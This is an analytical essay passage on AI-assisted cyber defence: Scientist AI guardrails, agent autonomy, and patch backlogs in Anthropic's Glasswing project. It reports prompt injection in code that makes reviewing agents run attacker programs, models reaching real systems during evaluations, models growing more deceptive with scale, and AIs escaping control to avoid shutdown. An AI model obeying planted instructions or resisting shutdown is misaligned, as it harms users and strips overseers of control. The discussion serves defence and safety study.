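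A loop cannot respond to an attack that its sensors do not register. In the 2025 contest, four of the flaws in PDFBox, a program for handling PDF files, went unpatched because no team's system had triggered them. A fraud score trained only on card payments cannot detect that a caller has persuaded a customer to make a bank transfer. Retraining it more often would not help, because the missing information is in other records or was never recorded.

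Even an existing sensor may record only part of the attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that attackers already divide their work among several AI models and companies, so each company may hold records that look harmless on their own. They recommend pooling such records and setting up decoy systems (honeypots) to attract AI attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so almost any activity on one is suspicious, even if the method is new. But a decoy detects only the attackers who touch it, and someone has to decide where to put it.

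## Whether defenders using non-agentic AI can keep pace

A decoy is useful only if somebody reads its alerts and repairs the weakness they reveal. Most defence depends on a similar chain, in which people and machines notice a problem, decide what to do, make a repair and install it wherever it is needed. This chain can adapt to an attacker even if no AI in it has its own goals, because the people and institutions in it do: a hospital, for example, will try to protect its records whatever kind of software it uses.

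Attackers have AI agents, while the defenders are programmers, security staff, managers and regulators who use non-agentic AI to answer questions or do bounded tasks. Defenders keep pace if they usually close a security gap before an attacker uses it, or remove the attacker before he does much harm. How quickly they can do this depends mostly on the slowest step, so AI that speeds up the other steps makes little difference.

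### Scientist AI

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would be a very capable non-agentic AI. Its world model generates theories to explain what it has observed, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Its training objective has a single best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. Their 2025 paper sets out a research plan rather than a finished system. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop a Scientist AI.

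Defenders could use a non-agentic AI to compare the risk of acting with the risk of waiting. Suppose a company's remote-login service has a flaw. The AI estimates a 3% chance that an intruder will use the flaw this week and cause £2 million of damage. It also estimates a 5% chance that installing the patch now will take the service down, at a cost of £200,000. The expected cost is £60,000 for waiting a week and £10,000 for installing the patch now, so the company should install it.

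Adaptive attackers complicate such forecasts. If the system predicts an attack on the login service and the company repairs the flaw, the attacker may turn to the email server, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was right when the system made it. Bengio and colleagues discuss the general problem using election forecasts, which can change the result they predict. They propose asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no influence. A defender would also need a forecast of what attackers would do after the company repaired the login service, because only that forecast accounts for attackers switching targets in response.

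A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely it is to cause various kinds of harm, and the guardrail blocks it if the risk is above a limit that people have set. For an agent that acts often, the limit has to be very low. With a limit of one in 1,000, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions a day, each exactly at the limit, has a 63% chance of causing harm within a day. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it screens cannot catch everything harmful.

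Bengio and colleagues would prefer that companies not build general-purpose agents as intelligent as people, but they suggest guardrails for any that companies do build. They acknowledge that some people may deliberately release an AI that tries to preserve itself. Guardrails would not help against such an AI, because only its operator can install them. A Scientist AI could help defenders predict attacks by other people's agents, find weaknesses and recognise intrusions, but someone else would have to act on its answers.

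### The case for giving defenders agents

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that giving defenders even very capable AI would be enough. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He thinks good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones because attacking is easier than defending, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and defenders have limited resources. Defenders may also need to prevent bad AGIs from being created at all. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems, which leaves extreme measures such as relying on a friendly AGI that does not let people correct it, or forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI.

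If Byrnes is right, giving defenders an agent does not solve the problem by itself. Waiting for human approval would slow the agent down much as it would a non-agentic system, and removing that delay means trusting the agent not to make a disastrous mistake or pursue something nobody asked for. Byrnes's friendly but uncorrectable AGI avoids the delay, but people would have to trust it completely.

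His argument is strongest for attacks that cause irreversible harm, because defenders who learn only from successful attacks would learn too late. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives a reason to expect some weaker attacks first. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down or replace it may try to escape human control even with a small chance of success, because waiting would leave it no chance. The first AIs to try may therefore be no stronger than the people opposing them. Defenders could learn from those failed attempts if they noticed them and used what they learned.

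Zhuo and colleagues make a more practical case for agents. They argue that tools that look for flaws are poor at predicting how attacks will happen, so defenders should train agents to attack and study what they do. Developers would release these agents in stages, based on each version's capabilities, and confine them to isolated cyber ranges that record every action. Defenders would use the records to produce patches, tests and separate defensive agents that only detect attacks, trace their causes and make repairs.

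Much of this is compatible with non-agentic defence on the networks that need protecting, since a company can install a patch without running the agent that wrote it. Containment is the weaker part of the proposal. Models have already reached real-world systems during security evaluations, and Zhuo and colleagues want to train agents specifically to attack. Even if a range contains current agents, it might fail to contain later ones.

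### Why defenders cannot delegate freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC official who observed that an attack on software clearly works or doesn't, argued more broadly in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A company that suffers no break-in this month may have good defences, or it may not have been attacked.

Defenders also have to work on systems that other people are using. An attacker's program that makes a mistake may just fail, but a defender's faulty patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, and a bad firewall rule can stop it doing business. According to Martin, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Some board members, he adds, would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by their own defences, except that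 they would have someone to reprimand for the second.

These difficulties affect any automatic defence, but they are worse for an agent, which may take an action that nobody has considered. The criteria for automated actions in Chismon's framework are how far the effects reach, how serious they are, how critical the system is, how predictable the action is and whether staff can reverse it. Giving human analysts summaries of reports about new threats is a low-risk start.

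The NCSC is building a national defence system called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly describes a plan for it to pair "red" agents that look for weaknesses with "blue" agents that protect against them, possibly without human intervention. But Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use. The NSA and allied agencies recommend introducing agentic AI gradually, with human oversight and clear accountability.

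A defensive agent can also give an attacker a way in. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, tested popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on an often-advertised use, checking other people's code for security problems. Instructions planted in the code could make the agent run an attacker's program on its user's computer. AI Now considers this weakness inherent in language models because they cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. It also doubts that human approval is an adequate safeguard, because people who get too many requests stop examining them.

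A non-agentic reviewer that can only return a verdict would be safer because it could not run the attacker's program. Planted text could still make the verdict wrong, which could do serious harm if a company relied on it to approve the code.

### The gap between finding and fixing flaws

The most detailed figures on the chain from discovery to repair come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners have used the company's most capable models since April 2026 to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteer maintainers. On 2 November it stood as follows:

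| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so not every row is a subset of the one above it. In the two steps that depend most on people, outside firms have reviewed only about one candidate in six, and maintainers have patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

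Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). That is a repair rate of 4%, compared with 12% in Anthropic's count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's count of 629 fixes includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". The higher figure is therefore the better estimate of how many flaws have been fixed. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

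Maintainers are patching flaws faster, but not fast enough to keep up with new reports. By 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to a count quoted by the security project Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 more flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of flaws patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number unpatched rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is somewhat smaller because some reports are duplicates or mistakes.

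Those mistakes also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl has published 34 of them, of which it judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's figures imply that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed are real, but that includes flaws a maintainer may see no need to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code.

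Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" what its models find. The service offers maintainers free scans and lets them check the results themselves. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything it had. This eases Anthropic's bottleneck by moving some of the validation to maintainers, who were already struggling to keep up. Some had asked the company to slow down its reports to give them time to design patches.

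Delay is dangerous partly because someone else may find the same flaw. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November, and attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the flaws first. The jump is so sudden that Anthropic may also have relabelled many old entries at once. But if honest researchers are finding the same flaws independently, criminals could too. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it has traced to Anthropic, so the delay does not yet seem to have led to many attacks.

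### Finding flaws in one's own code

The British government had more success with its own code. Its *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine government organisations met weekly to scan publicly available government code with leading AI models. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. The government has dealt with all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

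One flaw was in the automation behind an important digital service. An outsider could comment on a proposed code change and make the machine that processed the comment run part of it as a program. An attacker might have used this to steal access credentials and then alter the service's code. Ordinary scanners can miss flaws that depend on several parts working together, but the models were good at tracing such connections.

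The teams kept the models under close control. One team ran each codebase through six AI stages that challenged one another's conclusions, then had a person check every line and reject false alarms. Another team ran ordinary scanners first and had models investigate the results. The government concluded that models worked best as tightly limited parts of a structured process, and that the process mattered more than the choice of model. Some of the parts were agents, but people decided which findings to act on, so the trial is evidence that defenders can benefit greatly from AI without giving it much freedom.

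Here too, flaws could be found cheaply, but the findings still had to go through each organisation's usual process for testing and installing patches. The government also warns that AI can produce candidate flaws far faster than people can check them. But these organisations had staff responsible for the code and the authority to change it. Anthropic has the same advantage with its own systems, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That number is not directly comparable with the 629, because an internal "issue" may be much easier to fix than a flaw in published software.

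Careful checking can help even when somebody else owns the code. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted project that has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen's project checks every finding and supplies evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. This takes longer and limits how many findings it can report, but much more of the maintainers' time goes to reports that lead to fixes.

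### Whether agency would remove the bottleneck

An agent could take a vulnerability report, reproduce the flaw, write a patch, test it and move on to the next report. A non-agentic AI can do each of these jobs separately, with staff or ordinary software passing the results along. The agent saves the time between steps, which may be a small part of the total time.

Suppose the technical work on a patch takes five hours with non-agentic AI and three with an agent. Getting a manager's approval and waiting for a convenient time to install the patch take another 72 hours. If the company instead lets software install any patch that passes its tests, this last stage takes one hour.

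| | A person approves and installs each patch | Software installs any patch that passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic AI | 77 hours | 6 hours |
| Agent | 75 hours | 4 hours |

The agent saves two hours, while automatic installation saves 71 and needs only a simple rule. In this example, whether the company lets software act without approval matters far more than whether the AI is an agent. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends automatic installation wherever the company can accept the risk of an outage, because "delay is now the primary risk".

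Automatic installation also deploys bad patches faster. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, more than a third of the AI-written patches that passed every automatic test were still wrong. An agent would not fix this unless it were also better at judging patches, and that improvement would help a non-agentic system just as much. Formal proofs could replace some human review, but only for properties that someone has stated correctly.

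For open-source software, agents might only move the bottleneck from writing patches to reviewing them. A maintainer who received 5,000 finished patches instead of 5,000 reports would still have to review them all. This would be an improvement, because checking a good patch is usually quicker than writing one, but he would still have to decide whether each change suits the project and will not break other people's programs. He could let his own agent decide, but would then face Chismon's problem of answering for its mistakes.

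Agency matters more during an intrusion, when each step of the investigation depends on the result of the last one. Suppose an investigation takes 200 steps, such as reading a log or checking who has used an account. If a non-agentic AI suggests each step and a person takes a minute to approve and run it, the investigation takes three hours and 20 minutes. An agent that needs five seconds per step finishes in about 17 minutes. The Artex users described by the FBI gained privileged access in under three hours, so the slower investigation would end after they had gained access, even if it began as soon as they chose their target.

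Defenders can recover most of that time without giving the AI much power. If 190 of the steps only read information, software can run them as soon as the AI suggests them, and a person only has to approve the ten that change something. The investigation then takes about 26 minutes. This combination is arguably a weak agent, since it chooses its steps to reach an answer, but its range of actions is very narrow. Bengio and colleagues themselves list limiting an AI's range of actions and how far ahead it can plan among the ways to make agents less dangerous. The company still has to either keep someone on duty at three in the morning to give the ten approvals or authorise some reversible actions in advance.

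None of this addresses Byrnes's fear of an attack that does irreversible harm within minutes. Ten approvals would take too long, and even an agent might respond too late. Defenders would need protection already in place, or would have to stop the attacker before the attack began. Ordinary break-ins in 2026 leave more time, but defenders lose much of it waiting for people to check reports, approve patches and install them.

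People can reorganise that work, but it takes time. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares AI with the easy-to-use hacking tools that spread in the 2000s. Attackers used those tools, but serious defenders soon ran them on their own systems too, and disruption was greatest before defenders adapted. Open-source maintainers may have little time to adapt. EconoTimes reports that in January 2027 Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days, after which the technical details can become public.
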